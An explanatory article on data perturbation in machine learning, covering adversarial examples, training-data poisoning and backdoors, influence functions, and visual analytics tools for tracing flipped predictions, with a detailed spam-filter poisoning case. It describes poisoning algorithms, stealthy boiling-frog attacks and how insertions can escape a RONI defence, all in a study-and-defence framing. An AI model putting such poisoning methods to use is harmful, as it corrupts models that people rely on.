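# Data perturbation in machine learning models and the visual methods for tracing its effects on predictions

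## How changed data changes a prediction

Data perturbation, in machine learning, is any change to the data a model learns from or to an input it makes a prediction on. The change may come from an attacker, from chance (a mislabelled photograph, a faulty sensor) or from an analyst testing the model. Many perturbations leave the model's predictions unchanged, but others reverse a prediction, including some too small for a person to notice. Researchers in visual analytics, in which people analyse data and computed results through interactive, linked displays, build tools for finding the cause of such a reversal.

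Much of this work concerns classifiers, which are models that assign each input to one of a fixed set of classes, such as "spam" or "not spam" for an email. A classifier works on a list of numbers that describe the input, called features, such as the brightness of each pixel in a photograph or the count of each word in an email. Each input is a point in a space with one dimension per feature, and the classifier divides that space into regions, each assigned to a class. The decision boundary is the set of points where the classifier switches from one class to another.

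Moving either the input or the boundary can therefore change a prediction by putting the input on the other side of the boundary. In the training stage, an algorithm fits the model to examples whose classes people have already marked, so changing those examples moves the boundary. In the deployment stage, the model stays fixed and receives new inputs, so changing the data moves the input. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, classifies attacks by these stages. Data poisoning changes the training data so that the trained model predicts differently. The model trained before the change is the original model, and the one trained after it is the poisoned model. An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered slightly so that a trained model misclassifies it. A backdoor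 involves both stages because the model learns a behaviour from poisoned data during training, and that behaviour appears only when an input contains a chosen pattern, called the trigger.

### Attacks, accidents and tests

Perturbations differ in form as well as in place. Some change every feature by a tiny amount. Others have a structure, such as a large change to a few features or a recognisable pattern laid over the input. In *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models*, Silva, Maia and colleagues (2026) mention image attacks of both kinds, including an imperceptible loss of colour depth, a single altered pixel and a sticker on a traffic sign.

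Silva and colleagues study tabular data, where a small change is harder to define. A table often stores a category as a row of zeros with a single one. Adding 0.01 to every entry in that row is a tiny change by the measures that image researchers use, but the resulting record belongs to no category. Switching the record from one valid category to another changes two entries completely, yet could happen in practice. Their testing tool, AURORA, therefore checks whether altered records follow rules such as belonging to exactly one category, and uses the dataset to compute a plausible distance for changes. An altered record within that distance counts fully towards the model's measured weakness, while one at twice the distance counts one tenth as much.

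Vassilev and colleagues leave accidental faults out of their taxonomy, which makes sense for a document about security. The distinction between accidents and attacks matters less for tracing, because a wrong label has the same effect on the decision boundary whether an annotator or an attacker supplied it. Intent mainly affects which perturbation occurs. Accidents are more or less random, while an attacker searches for the change that does the most damage. An analyst testing a model may make random changes or search for the most damaging one.

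Security researchers usually describe an attacker by goal, knowledge, capability and strategy. *Explaining Vulnerabilities to Adversarial Machine Learning through Visual Analytics* (Ma, Xie and colleagues, 2019) applies this scheme to poisoning. The attacker's goal may be to have particular inputs misclassified, which is a targeted attack, or to raise the model's overall error until it is unusable, which the paper calls a reliability attack. Knowledge ranges from white-box, where the attacker knows the model and its training data, to black-box, where the attacker knows little and may only be able to submit inputs and see the predictions. Capability is what the attacker can alter and when, usually within a budget such as a maximum number of inserted training examples or, for attacks on inputs, a maximum change per feature. Strategy is how the attacker tries to get the largest effect within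 that budget.

Ma and colleagues assume a white-box attacker, reasoning that the worst case shows the upper limit of a model's vulnerability. Results from that setting probably overstate what a black-box attacker could do.

### Moving the input across the boundary

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) gives the best-known explanation of why a change that nobody notices can move an input into another class. It begins with a linear classifier, which multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the products and a constant, and picks one class if the total is positive and the other if it is negative.

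Suppose an attacker may change each feature by at most e. To push the score down as far as possible, the attacker lowers every feature that has a positive weight by e and raises every feature that has a negative weight by e. Each feature then takes e times the absolute size of its weight off the score, and the whole shift is

e × (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|).

The total effect on the score can grow with the number of features, even when the limit e on each feature's change stays the same. If 1,000 features have weights of size 0.1, some positive and some negative, and e is 0.01, the absolute weights add up to 100 and the score can move by 1. An input with a score of 0.5 can then end at −0.5, in the other class, although no feature has moved by more than 0.01. With only ten such features, the same attack would move the score by 0.01, too little to change this input's class.

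The effect on the score depends on the direction of the changes. If a coin toss decides whether each feature goes up or down by 0.01, most of the effects cancel, and the score in this example typically moves by about 0.03 instead of 1. This is why a model can perform well under ordinary noise and still fail against an attacker whose changes are no larger.

Goodfellow and colleagues tested the argument on a linear model that told handwritten 3s from 7s. Its error rate was 1.6% on ordinary images and 99% on adversarial ones. The changes were visible, with e set to 0.25 on a scale where pixels run from 0 to 1. The researchers defend that figure on the grounds that each pixel essentially records ink or no ink, and that people can still read the digits without difficulty.

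In a neural network, which has no single weight per pixel, the gradient can be used instead. It gives, for each pixel, the rate at which the model's error measure rises as that pixel gets brighter. The fast gradient sign method, which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, computes the gradient once and moves every pixel by a fixed amount, e, in whichever direction raises the error. With e at 0.25, one kind of neural network misclassified 89.4% of the altered digits, with an average confidence of 97.6%. Goodfellow and colleagues also changed how GoogLeNet, a much larger network for photographs, classified an image with e at 0.007, about the smallest step an ordinary 8-bit image file can record.

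Training on adversarial examples cut the 89.4% error rate to 17.9% in a network of the same kind, whereas training on randomly perturbed digits left it at 86.2% or 90.4%, depending on the type of noise. This fits the arithmetic above, since random noise seldom lines up with the weights.

The linear argument is correct for linear models, but how well it explains the behaviour of deep networks is less clear. Many networks are only piecewise linear, meaning that different linear formulas hold in different regions of the input space. If the explanation were right as stated, a single formula should roughly hold all the way from an image to its adversarial version. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports a direct test, in which the path between the two crossed many regions. The directions picked by the fast gradient sign method also tended to cross more regions than random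 directions did. Small effects could still add up along such a path if neighbouring formulas have similar slopes, but that is a weaker claim than local linearity. For deep networks, the linear argument provides a reliable way to generate adversarial examples with little computation, but it only partly explains why they exist.

### Moving the boundary across the input

Poisoning is the older concern in some applications. Vassilev and colleagues date the first poisoning attacks, on software that generated signatures for computer worms, to 2006, and attacks on spam filters to 2008. The 2025 survey *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* credits Barreno and colleagues with introducing the idea of poisoning.

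A simple example is a classifier with one feature that computes the mean of each class in the training data and assigns a new point to the class with the nearer mean. The boundary lies halfway between the two means. Class A has training points at 0, 1 and 2, and class B has training points at 8, 9 and 10, so the means are 1 and 9 and the boundary is at 5. The classifier therefore assigns a new point at 6 to class B.

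An attacker now inserts three training points at 7 and labels them A. The mean of A rises to 4 and the boundary moves to 6.5. The prediction for the point at 6 therefore changes to A, even though that point and the original training data are unchanged.

| Training data | Mean of A | Mean of B | Boundary | Class of the point at 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1 | 9 | 5 | B |
| Three points at 7 inserted as A | 4 | 9 | 6.5 | A |
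| One inserted point removed | 3.4 | 9 | 6.2 | A |
| Two inserted points removed | 2.5 | 9 | 5.75 | B |
| One inserted point and the original point at 10 removed | 3.4 | 8.5 | 5.95 | B |

The obvious way to find the training example responsible for a prediction is leave-one-out retraining. This means removing one example, retraining the model, measuring how the prediction changes, then putting the example back and repeating the process with the next. The procedure has a long history in statistics, but it takes a lot of computation, and *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025) calls it typically infeasible for the large datasets of deep learning. Researchers therefore often estimate its result with influence functions, formulas that need no retraining.

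Leave-one-out retraining takes little compute with nine training points, but it still fails here. Removing any one of the three inserted points leaves the boundary at 6.2, so the model still classifies the point at 6 as A. Removing any one of the six original points does not restore B either. If influence is judged by the predicted class, the method gives every training example an influence of zero, although the three inserted points caused the change.

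The attack is hard to trace because it inserts one more point than it needs. Two inserted points would also have flipped the prediction, but they would have been easier to trace, because removing either one would have flipped it back. A single labelling mistake is easier still to trace. If an annotator mislabels the original point at 8 as an A, the boundary moves to 6.125 and the prediction for the point at 6 flips to A. Removing the mislabelled point restores B, so leave-one-out retraining finds it at once.

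Measuring how far the boundary moves reveals some effects that the class label misses. Removing one inserted point moves the boundary by 0.3, more than removing any original point moves it in that direction, though removing the original point at 10 comes close at 0.25. Removing all three inserted points moves the boundary by 1.5, more than the 0.9 found by adding their separate effects, because each removal leaves fewer points in A and gives the remaining ones more weight. *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (2026) identifies the same gap in the standard influence-function estimate for a group, which adds its members' separate scores and so ignores their interactions.

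Leave-one-out influence can miss a training point's effect on a prediction even when no attacker has altered the data. *Integrated Influence* (Yang, Gu and Sun, 2025) gives an example from regression, where the model predicts a number. One training point sits in a cluster with two others, close to a test point. The fitted curve passes exactly through that training point and stays the same when it is removed, so its leave-one-out influence is zero. The paper's explanation is that removal deletes only the information unique to an example and leaves the information it shares with others. Its method replaces all the training labels with uninformative ones, then restores the true labels in steps and adds up each example's effect across those steps.

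Researchers can also test groups of examples directly, but the number of groups grows very fast. A dataset of 10,000 examples contains almost 50 million pairs. Data Shapley, a method that averages an example's effect over all possible subsets of the training data, accounts for interactions but requires even more retraining, so in practice researchers approximate it. Someone investigating an unknown poisoning has to search for the group responsible, but no search is needed when the groups are known beforehand. *GUDA* (2026), for example, divides an image generator's training data into classes or artistic styles and estimates how the model would behave without one of them.

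In *How Many and Which Training Points Would Need to be Removed*, Yang, Jain and Wallace (2023) search for a set of training examples whose removal would flip a given prediction. They estimate each example's effect on the prediction, then add examples to the set, starting with those that push hardest towards the predicted class, until the estimated prediction flips. A refined version repeats the search inside that set to make it smaller. In one case, a model wrongly judged a favourable film review to be negative, and removing a single negative training review that shared words such as "sex" and "drugs" with it would have reversed the judgement. Sets this small are the exception. With word counts as features, the refined search needed an average of 151 of the 6,920 training reviews, counting only the predictions for which it found a set.

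### What counts as a correct trace

An analyst can trace a shift in a prediction to training examples, input features or components inside the model, such as single neurons or whole layers. *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes methods by which of these three they score, and argues that all three families rely on much the same techniques. Scoring training examples by how much they affected a given prediction is called training data attribution. Scores for the features of an image are usually displayed as a saliency map, which shows the regions on which a prediction depends, according to the method used. Leave-one-out retraining also has counterparts for features and components, in which an analyst covers one patch of an image or disturbs one neuron and measures the change in the output.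 Covering one patch at a time can miss patches that matter, just as removing one example at a time can miss examples, because two patches may each be enough on their own to support a prediction.

A display can also show what surrounds a prediction without identifying its cause. Ma and colleagues want a display to show, among other things, how close an example lies to the decision boundary and whether any of its nearest neighbours are poisoned. In the one-dimensional case, the neighbours reveal the attack, since the three training points closest to 6 are the three inserted at 7. But the points nearest an example aren't always the ones that changed its prediction. If the attacker had instead inserted one point at 17 with the label A, the boundary would have moved to 7 and flipped the prediction, although the inserted point would have been further from 6 than any other. Leave-one-out retraining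 would find that point, even though a display of nearest neighbours would miss it.

A trace needs a test that does not depend on how the display looks or how the score was calculated. The natural test is to undo the proposed cause and check whether the shift in the prediction disappears. If the proposed cause is a set of training examples, the analyst removes or corrects them, retrains the model and checks the prediction. If it is a set of input features, the analyst restores their original values. If it is a unit inside the network, the analyst resets the unit's activity to its value on the unaltered input and lets the rest of the computation run. Zhang and colleagues call the general approach counterfactual evaluation and consider it more rigorous than the alternatives, though often too resource-intensive to carry out.

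Yang, Jain and Wallace ran this retraining test on five text datasets, using simple models for which influence estimates behave well. With word counts as features, they found a candidate set of training examples to remove for 78% of the film reviews they tested, and retraining without the set flipped the prediction for the same 78%. For tweets, with features from the language model BERT, they found a set for 90% but flipped only 68%, so roughly one set in four failed. On student essays, they found a set for about one prediction in ten with either type of feature. An influence estimate that has not been checked by retraining is therefore only a candidate trace. *Groups Don't Move as One* (2026) similarly describes influence estimates as approximations that should not serve as definitive evidence about individual examples.

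More than one trace can pass the test. The last row of the table shows a pair of removals that restores B, although one of the two points is a genuine example from class B. An analyst who accepted that pair would have undone the shift but wrongly attributed half of it to the genuine example. Yang, Jain and Wallace also acknowledge that several different sets may each flip a prediction. The size of the removed set matters too, because deleting enough of the training data will change almost any prediction. A sensible comparison is to remove the same number of examples at random and see whether the prediction changes.

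Training a neural network usually involves random choices, such as the starting values of its weights and the order of the examples, so two runs on identical data can disagree about an input near the decision boundary. If a prediction flips after examples are removed and the model is retrained, this randomness alone may be the cause. To check, the analyst can retrain several times on the unchanged data and count how often the prediction flips.

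## A spam filter with inserted training emails

Companies that run spam filters keep retraining them on new email, some of it written by spammers. Ma and colleagues built a visual analytics system for studying what a spammer, or anyone else who can add training data, could do to a classifier. The model's owner simulates an attack and then examines the result in linked displays.

The main case is a filter trained on 400 emails, 157 of them spam, from the public dataset Spambase. Each email is a list of 57 numbers that describe its word frequencies and sentence lengths. The filter is a logistic regression, a linear classifier that converts its score into a probability. The simulated attacker picks one training email as the target and may add emails to the training data but not alter or remove any. The attack succeeds when the retrained filter assigns the target to the other class.

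### Choosing what to insert

The system contains two attacks, Binary-Search and StingRay. Each attack finds the training example in the opposite class that is nearest to the target, makes a new example from it, inserts the new example with the opposite class's label and retrains the model. It repeats these steps until the model's prediction for the target flips or the budget runs out.

Ma and colleagues use the name Binary-Search for an algorithm that Burkard and Lagesse (2017) published in *Analysis of Causative Attacks Against SVMs Learning from Data Streams*, a study of classifiers that keep learning from incoming data. The algorithm first considers the midpoint between the target and its nearest neighbour in the opposite class. If the current model assigns that midpoint to the target's class, the algorithm moves halfway back towards the neighbour and tries again. Each example therefore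 has the label that the model already predicts for it when the attack inserts it.

The one-feature classifier from the previous section shows how this works. Class A has points at 0, 1 and 2, and class B has points at 8, 9 and 10. The attacker again wants the classifier to label the point at 6 as A instead of B.

| Step | Nearest A point | Inserted midpoint | Boundary after retraining | Class of the point at 6 |
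|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 4 | 5.38 | B |
| 2 | 4 | 5 | 5.70 | B |
| 3 | 5 | 5.5 | 5.96 | B |
| 4 | 5.5 | 5.75 | 6.16 | A |

Each insertion moves the boundary closer to the target, so the next midpoint can be closer too. The attack takes four insertions, although two points at 7 would have been enough. Binary-Search never starts with a point at 7, because the original model assigns that point to B.

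StingRay comes from *When Does Machine Learning FAIL?*, a 2018 paper on attackers with limited knowledge and abilities. Ma and colleagues use a simple version, which copies the target's nearest neighbour in the opposite class, randomly changes features that matter little to the model, and inserts the copy that ends up closest to the target. The original version has more safeguards against discovery. In one of the 2018 paper's examples, an attacker wants a malware detector to pass a malicious Android app. The attacker takes similar but harmless apps and changes some of their features to match the malicious app's, though not necessarily the most suspicious ones. The attacker doesn't control the labels, so the altered apps must still look harmless to whoever labels the training data. The original algorithm also discards any altered copy that noticeably worsens the model by itself, and stops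 the attack if the model's overall performance drops too far.

Ma and colleagues' simulations stop inserting examples as soon as the target flips, whereas the original StingRay makes extra copies in case a defence filters some out. Stopping at the flip makes the attacks easier to trace, because removing the last inserted example restores the previous training set, on which the model still classified the target correctly. If training involves no randomness, leave-one-out retraining is therefore certain to find at least one inserted example whose removal flips the target back. In the table, removing the point at 5.5 or the one at 5.75 restores B, while removing the point at 4 or the one at 5 does not. Leave-one-out retraining can lose this certainty if the attacker inserts a few extra examples.

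### Measuring how vulnerable each example is

Before the analyst chooses a target, the system computes two measures for every training example. One is the distance to the decision boundary, since the prediction for an example close to the boundary should be easier to change. The system picks random directions and moves outwards from the example along each in steps of fixed length, checking the model's prediction after every step. It counts the steps until the predicted class changes, then multiplies the smallest count across all directions by the step length to get the distance.

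This works for any classifier because it requires only predictions. However, the estimate is usually too large because random directions seldom point straight at the boundary. For a linear classifier, the best of 1,000 random directions typically gives about two and a half times the true distance with 57 features, and nearly nine times with 784 features, as in a small image. The error is similar for every example in a linear model, so the estimates still rank examples reasonably well. Both of Ma and colleagues' cases use logistic regression, where the exact distance is the size of the score divided by the length of the weight vector.

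The other measure, the minimum cost of a successful attack, is the number of examples that an attacker with an unlimited budget would have to insert to flip the target's prediction. The system finds it by running each attack on each training example and counting the insertions. It then colours the result by poisoning rate, the inserted examples as a percentage of the training data. Red marks rates below 5%, which Ma and colleagues consider high risk because the attack needs so few insertions. Yellow marks rates from 5% to 20%, and green marks higher rates, at which the attacker would probably be caught.

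The "minimum" count is the number of insertions one particular algorithm used, and a better algorithm might need fewer. In the one-feature example, Binary-Search uses four insertions, but the first is unnecessary. If the attacker leaves out the point at 4 and keeps the other three, the boundary is at 6.10 and the point at 6 is still in class A. A red bar is therefore good evidence that an example is easy to flip, but a green bar shows only that these two attacks could not flip it easily.

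### Following email 40 through the views

The analyst starts with a data table that has one row per training email. Each row lists the email's actual and predicted labels, its distance to the decision boundary, the number of insertions each attack needs, and the filter's accuracy and recall (the share of spam it catches) after the attack. The analyst sorts the table by recall and finds email 40. A Binary-Search attack on this email took 51 insertions and lowered recall by 0.09. Clicking on a row and choosing an attack opens the remaining views.

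The model overview is a radar chart with one line for the original model and one for the poisoned model. Its axes show the four counts of right and wrong predictions for the two classes, plus accuracy, recall and two other summary scores. For email 40, missed spam emails rose from 16 to 30 and caught spam emails fell from 141 to 127, so recall dropped from 0.90 to 0.81. For both models, the missed and caught emails add up to 157, the number of spam emails in the training data, so these figures describe performance on the training emails. The effect on new email could be larger or smaller.

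The system then maps the emails using t-SNE, which places examples with similar features near each other in two dimensions, though such maps can shift when the data change. Colour shows the predicted class, a dark border marks an inserted email, and stripes mark an email whose prediction changed. The two classes and the inserted emails overlapped heavily around email 40. The predictions for more than 20 other emails changed from spam to non-spam, although the attack did not target them.

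Ma and colleagues call these flips the main cause of the lower recall, but at least 21 emails flipped, while the number of missed spam emails rose by only 14. The other flips, at least seven of them, must have been ordinary emails that the original filter had wrongly marked as spam, or else some spam emails must have flipped the other way and offset them. The first explanation seems more likely, because inserting non-spam examples makes the filter less prone to mark emails as spam. In that case, the attack also corrected some of the filter's mistakes, a change that recall does not measure.

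The instance attribute view shows how far each email moved relative to the decision boundary. Each row has a vertical line for the boundary and two circles joined by an arrow, one for the original model's prediction and one for the poisoned model's. The distance from a circle to the line is proportional to the email's estimated distance from the boundary. Most of the emails that flipped had started close to the boundary, so a small shift in it was enough to move them across.

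Each row of the feature view shows one feature, with bars for its distribution among spam, non-spam and inserted emails. The analyst can rank the features by their importance to either model. The inserted emails varied widely in how often they used the words "will" and "email". Ma and colleagues take this as a sign that email 40 differs a lot from non-spam emails in its use of those words, and suggest that an attacker could use the difference when writing poisoned emails. Binary-Search's method supports their reading, because it places insertions along a path from a non-spam email to the target, so they spread out most on the features where the two ends of the path differ.

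### The neighbour graph

The local impact view comes closest to tracing the cause of a flip. It is a graph whose nodes are the target, the inserted emails, the other emails that flipped, and the nearest neighbours of each (seven in both of the paper's cases). An edge shows how much one email affects the prediction for another. The system measures this effect as the change in predicted probability under leave-one-out retraining on the poisoned data, so the graph can show effects too small to flip a prediction.

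The graph doesn't show the direction of an email's influence, because the system takes the absolute value of the change. A thick edge could come from an email that pushed the target towards the wrong class or from one that was holding it back. Edges also connect only near neighbours, so an inserted example far from the target has no edge to it even if it moved the boundary a long way, as the single point at 17 did in the previous section.

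Each target or flipped email has two rings around it. The inner ring shows the mix of classes among its nearest original neighbours, and the outer ring shows the mix once the inserted emails are counted. For email 40, the outer ring consists entirely of inserted emails. Ma and colleagues conclude that an attack on this email must surround it completely to succeed. The graph does not establish that, because Binary-Search keeps inserting examples halfway between the target and its nearest neighbour, so its insertions crowd around the target whether or not the attack needs all of them.

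Inserted emails with a greater total effect appear darker, and five of the target's neighbours were noticeably dark. Ma and colleagues' domain expert found that the insertions close to the target were essential to flipping it, and suggested that an attacker might be able to drop the distant ones. Similarly, the attack in the one-feature example did not need the point at 4, which was the furthest from the target. An analyst could test this for email 40 by deleting the distant insertions and retraining the filter once. If the target stayed flipped, the remaining emails would be a smaller and more convincing trace than the original 51.

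### A cheaper target and a quieter attack

The expert also looked for attacks that would do similar damage with fewer insertions. Attacking email 80 took 29 insertions and lowered recall by 0.07, which is about 11 more missed spam emails. This attack did more damage per insertion than the one on email 40. The expert noted that an attacker could combine several targets that each need few insertions over time. This is called a boiling-frog attack because no single step is large enough to cause alarm.

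For comparison, Ma and colleagues ran the system on a classifier that distinguishes handwritten 6s from 8s, trained on 200 images of each digit. They chose image 152, an 8, as the target because StingRay had to insert the most training images to get it misclassified.

| | Email 40 | Email 80 | Digit image 152 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inserted examples | 51 | 29 | 14 |
| As a percentage of the original 400 | 12.75% | 7.25% | 3.5% |
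| As a percentage of the poisoned training data | 11.3% | 6.8% | 3.4% |
| Change in recall | −0.09 | −0.07 | no significant change |

The paper defines the poisoning rate as a percentage of the entire training data, but its reported rates are percentages of the original 400 examples. Including the inserted emails in the total lowers the rates slightly, as the third row shows, but does not change the risk colour of any of these three attacks.

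Image 152 was the hardest target for StingRay, so the attack could flip any of the 400 images with 14 insertions or fewer. No other image changed class, and the two models' performance lines overlapped in the overview, so someone who monitored only accuracy or recall would have missed the attack. On the map, the 6s and 8s formed separate clusters. The inserted images reached from the 6s to the edge of the 8s, where image 152 was.

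The expert suggested that image 152 was vulnerable because it had so few training examples around it. The number of features probably matters too. Each image has 784 pixels, nearly twice the number of training images, and a linear classifier with that many features can usually change its prediction for one image without changing the others. The spam filter has only 57 features for 400 emails, and its classes overlap, so moving the boundary past one email is likely to affect others. As defences, the expert proposed adding more verified training examples and reducing the number of features, both of which would make it harder to change the prediction for one image alone.

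The instance attribute view placed image 152 just across the boundary, with a low predicted probability for its new class. The expert inferred that the attack was unstable and that further changes to the data might flip the image back. This is partly because the simulation stops at the first success, which usually leaves the target just past the boundary. A real attacker could continue for a few more steps and get a more durable result.

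Ma and colleagues call the spam case a reliability attack, but both algorithms try to flip the filter's prediction for one chosen email rather than raise its overall error. The analyst then picks the target whose side effects are worst. An attack designed to lower recall directly might achieve more with 51 insertions. Adding examples to only one class also tilts a classifier towards that class, and Ma and colleagues do not test the effect of inserting 51 ordinary non-spam emails. It is therefore unclear how much of the drop in recall came from the careful placement of the insertions.

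### How far the evidence goes

Apart from the two cases, the evidence for the system is a group interview with four experts in adversarial machine learning, one of whom was a co-author. The interview lasted about an hour and a half and included an introduction, a tutorial based on the two cases and time for the experts to explore the data. They liked the system. One considered the neighbour graph effective for tracing the cause of a flipped label, and another found the circles and arrows easier to read than a table. The co-author said the team often had to explain the displays again during the first hour. Ma and colleagues accept that new users may need a long time to learn the system.

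The interview gathered opinions but did not measure whether analysts find the cause of a flip more often or faster with the system than with only a list of leave-one-out scores. The case studies can't settle this either, because the people who built the system chose the examples and knew how the attacks worked.

Computing the number of insertions needed to attack each of 400 training examples took about 15 minutes. A dataset of 60,000 has 150 times as many targets, and each retraining would take roughly 150 times as long, so the same calculation would take more than seven months even if each attack needed no more insertions than before. Ma and colleagues propose attacking only a sample of the examples, or giving up on a target once the number of insertions passes a limit. The displays reach their limits with less data. Circles on the map begin to overlap above about 1,000 examples, and the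 neighbour graph can hold up to 100 nodes. The attack on email 40 produces at least 73 nodes before the graph adds any neighbours.

Another limit is the assumption of a white-box attacker. *When Does Machine Learning FAIL?* breaks this assumption into four parts: what the attacker knows about the features, the learning algorithm and the training examples, and which features the attacker can change. An attacker who has never seen the training emails would have to collect others, train a substitute filter and hope the attack also works on the real one. Binary-Search also produces a list of 57 numbers, so a spammer would still need to write an email with those word frequencies and get it into the training data with a non-spam label.

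The system can also label the poisoned examples because it inserted them. The dark borders, the outer rings and the poisoned bars in the feature view depend on these labels. An analyst with a faulty filter and no list of suspicious emails would have none of these markings. The analyst could still compute the edges of the graph, but would have to use leave-one-out effects alone to judge which emails caused the problem.

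*When Does Machine Learning FAIL?* describes an automatic defence for an analyst in that position, called targeted RONI ("reject on negative impact"). The method starts from a known misclassification. It draws small random subsets of the training data that produce a correct prediction for the target, adds one suspect example to each subset, and retrains. If the prediction flips in a large enough share of the subsets, the method rejects the suspect. Each example has more weight in a small subset, so the method may detect a suspect that has little effect on the full model. But it still tests one example at a time, and according to the paper, StingRay's insertions may escape it because they flip the target's prediction only as a group.

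### Later systems for unknown poison

Later visual systems have removed some of these limits, though often by giving up the link to individual training examples. Some still start from data that someone has already identified as poisoned. *Poison in the Wires* (BSides Las Vegas, 2025) introduced GraphLeak, an open-source tool that draws datasets as networks and lets users compare a poisoned one with a clean one. *PORDE* (2023) replaces simulated poison with a real-world case, visualising reviews from food delivery apps where restaurants reward customers for positive reviews and so bias any model trained on the reviews.

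Most research on visual methods for finding the unknown source of a problem concerns federated learning, in which many devices, called clients, train a shared model without handing over their data. In each round, a central server sends the current model to some of the clients. Each client trains the model on its own data and returns the updated version. The server then averages these updated models, giving more weight to clients with more data. Because the server never receives the training examples, an analyst there can trace a problem to a client but not to a specific example.

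Meng, Wei and colleagues (2021) built *VADAF* for this setting. An anomaly detector flags unusual clients from their model parameters and training scores, and the analyst then examines the flagged clients in linked views. The detector needs no labels identifying the attackers. Meng and colleagues point out that poor data or faulty hardware can produce the same signs as an attack, and that an honest client whose data differ from everyone else's may also stand out. The analyst therefore has to work out which flagged clients are malicious.

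Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) show in *Visualizing the Shadows* how this kind of detection can fail. They simulated 50 clients, some of which mislabelled their training images, for example labelling cars as trucks. They then plotted the clients' model updates in three dimensions using PCA, which projects data onto the directions in which they vary most. Users know which clients are malicious, so they can see whether the plot separates them from the honest ones. It sometimes does, but the groups merged when 5 malicious clients attacked early in training, and the attack had little effect on the model. The groups also merged with 30 malicious clients, because most of the updates then came from attackers. An analyst looking for outliers on that plot would have found none, or might have suspected the honest minority.

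Fang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) designed *FACDVis* for this problem. The system examines how each client's model performs and behaves over the rounds, then differences in its parameters, and does not rely on most clients being honest. They report an average accuracy of 94% in identifying abnormal clients, even when more than 80% of the clients are abnormal. In that case, calling every client abnormal would already be right more than 80% of the time, so the share of honest clients wrongly accused would be a better measure of the system's usefulness. Automatic methods address the same task without a display. *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning* (2024), for instance, presents a method that identifies malicious clients after an attack, with a proof of security under a formal definition of poisoning.

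When the training data are unavailable, an analyst can look for evidence in the finished model. *Poisoned classifiers are not only backdoored, they are fundamentally broken* (Sun, Agarwal and Kolter, 2020) describes a way to do this for image classifiers with backdoors. The analyst needs some test images but does not need to know the trigger. Adversarial examples for an ordinary network tend to look like noise, so the analyst first builds a smoothed version of the classifier, which adds random noise to many copies of an image, removes the noise with a second network and takes the most frequent prediction. Adversarial examples for the smoothed version contain visible shapes and colours. If the classifier has a backdoor, these often include distinct patches in the colours of the trigger.

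The analyst then cuts out a suspicious patch, or makes a new one in the same colour, and pastes it onto other images. If most of them switch to a single class, the patch works as a trigger. Sun and colleagues found that such patches often worked as well as the attacker's own trigger, or better, whereas patches made in the same way from clean classifiers did not. The analyst can therefore test the suspected cause directly, which the displays of Ma and colleagues do not allow when the poison is unknown. Choosing the patch still takes judgement, and Sun and colleagues admit that their experience may have helped them choose well. The method also works only for patch triggers, and it cannot identify the training images from which the classifier learned the backdoor.

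## Tracing a prediction to training images with influence functions

Influence functions estimate the results of leave-one-out retraining without training the model again. They come from statistics, where researchers in the 1970s and 1980s mostly applied them to small datasets, one with only 24 examples. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) made them practical for much larger models.

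Koh and Liang's main example is a classifier that distinguishes dogs from fish in photographs. They trained it on 1,800 images, 900 of each animal. They took Inception v3, a large image network with published weights, and retrained only its last layer. The rest of the network turns each photograph into a fixed list of features, and the last layer works as a logistic regression on those features. The classifier got 591 of 600 test images right.

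### Deriving the influence score

A model's loss on an example is a number that measures how badly it predicts that example's label. Let θ stand for the model's parameters, which here are the weights of the last layer. L(z, θ) is the loss on an example z, and R(θ) is the average loss over all n training examples. Training searches for the parameters θ* that make R as small as possible. At that minimum, the average loss has no slope in any direction:

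∇R(θ*) = 0

In this section, the gradient ∇ lists how fast a loss rises as each parameter (rather than each pixel) increases.

Now suppose that one training example, z, receives a small extra weight, ε. Training then minimises R(θ) + εL(z, θ), and the best parameters move to a new position, θ(ε). The slope at the new minimum is also zero:

∇R(θ(ε)) + ε∇L(z, θ(ε)) = 0

The next step is to differentiate this equation with respect to ε and then set ε to zero. The first term changes because the parameters move. How fast it changes depends on the Hessian, H, a square table of second derivatives that describes how the average loss curves around its minimum. The second term leaves the gradient of the example's own loss:

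H × dθ/dε + ∇L(z, θ*) = 0

Solving for the movement of the parameters gives

dθ/dε = −H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ*)

An analyst wants to know about a prediction, so the last step converts this movement into a change in the loss on a test image, t. By the chain rule, that takes one more multiplication, by the gradient of the test loss:

influence of z on t = −∇L(t, θ*)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ*)

Each training example starts with a weight of 1/n, so removing z corresponds to setting ε to −1/n. Removal therefore changes the test loss by an estimated −1/n times the influence. A positive influence means that giving z more weight raises the test loss, so z is harmful to the correct prediction, while a negative influence means that z is helpful.

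In the dog-and-fish classifier, the gradient for a training image shows how the weights would change if that image counted for more. In logistic regression, the gradient's size is proportional to the probability the model assigns to the wrong class. All else equal, an image the model correctly classifies with 90% confidence has ten times the effect of one it correctly classifies with 99% confidence. The gradient for the test image shows which changes to the weights would make its prediction worse.

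The inverse Hessian accounts for the rest of the training data. If many training images depend on a particular combination of weights, changing that combination raises the average loss steeply, so one image can hardly move it. Koh and Liang left this term out when calculating influence for a logistic regression that distinguishes handwritten 1s from 7s. Every training 7 then appeared to help the model recognise a test 7, although many were harmful.

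### A worked example and the assumptions

The one-feature classifier from the first section shows roughly how accurate the approximation is. After the attack, class A has points at 0, 1 and 2 and three inserted points at 7, so its mean is 4. The mean is the number m that minimises the average of ½(x − m)² over the points, so the formula applies to it. The gradient for a point x is m − x, and the Hessian is 1.

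Extra weight on a point at 7 therefore moves the mean at a rate of 3. Removing that point, one of six, should lower the mean by 3/6, or 0.5, and the boundary by half of that, 0.25. The boundary actually falls by 0.3. The true shift from removing a single point is always n/(n − 1) times the estimate, so the correction is large with six points and negligible with 1,800.

The estimate is much worse when all three inserted points are removed together. Adding their scores predicts that the boundary will fall by 0.75, but it falls by 1.5. More data would not fix this if the inserted points still made up half of the class, because removing half of a class is not a small change.

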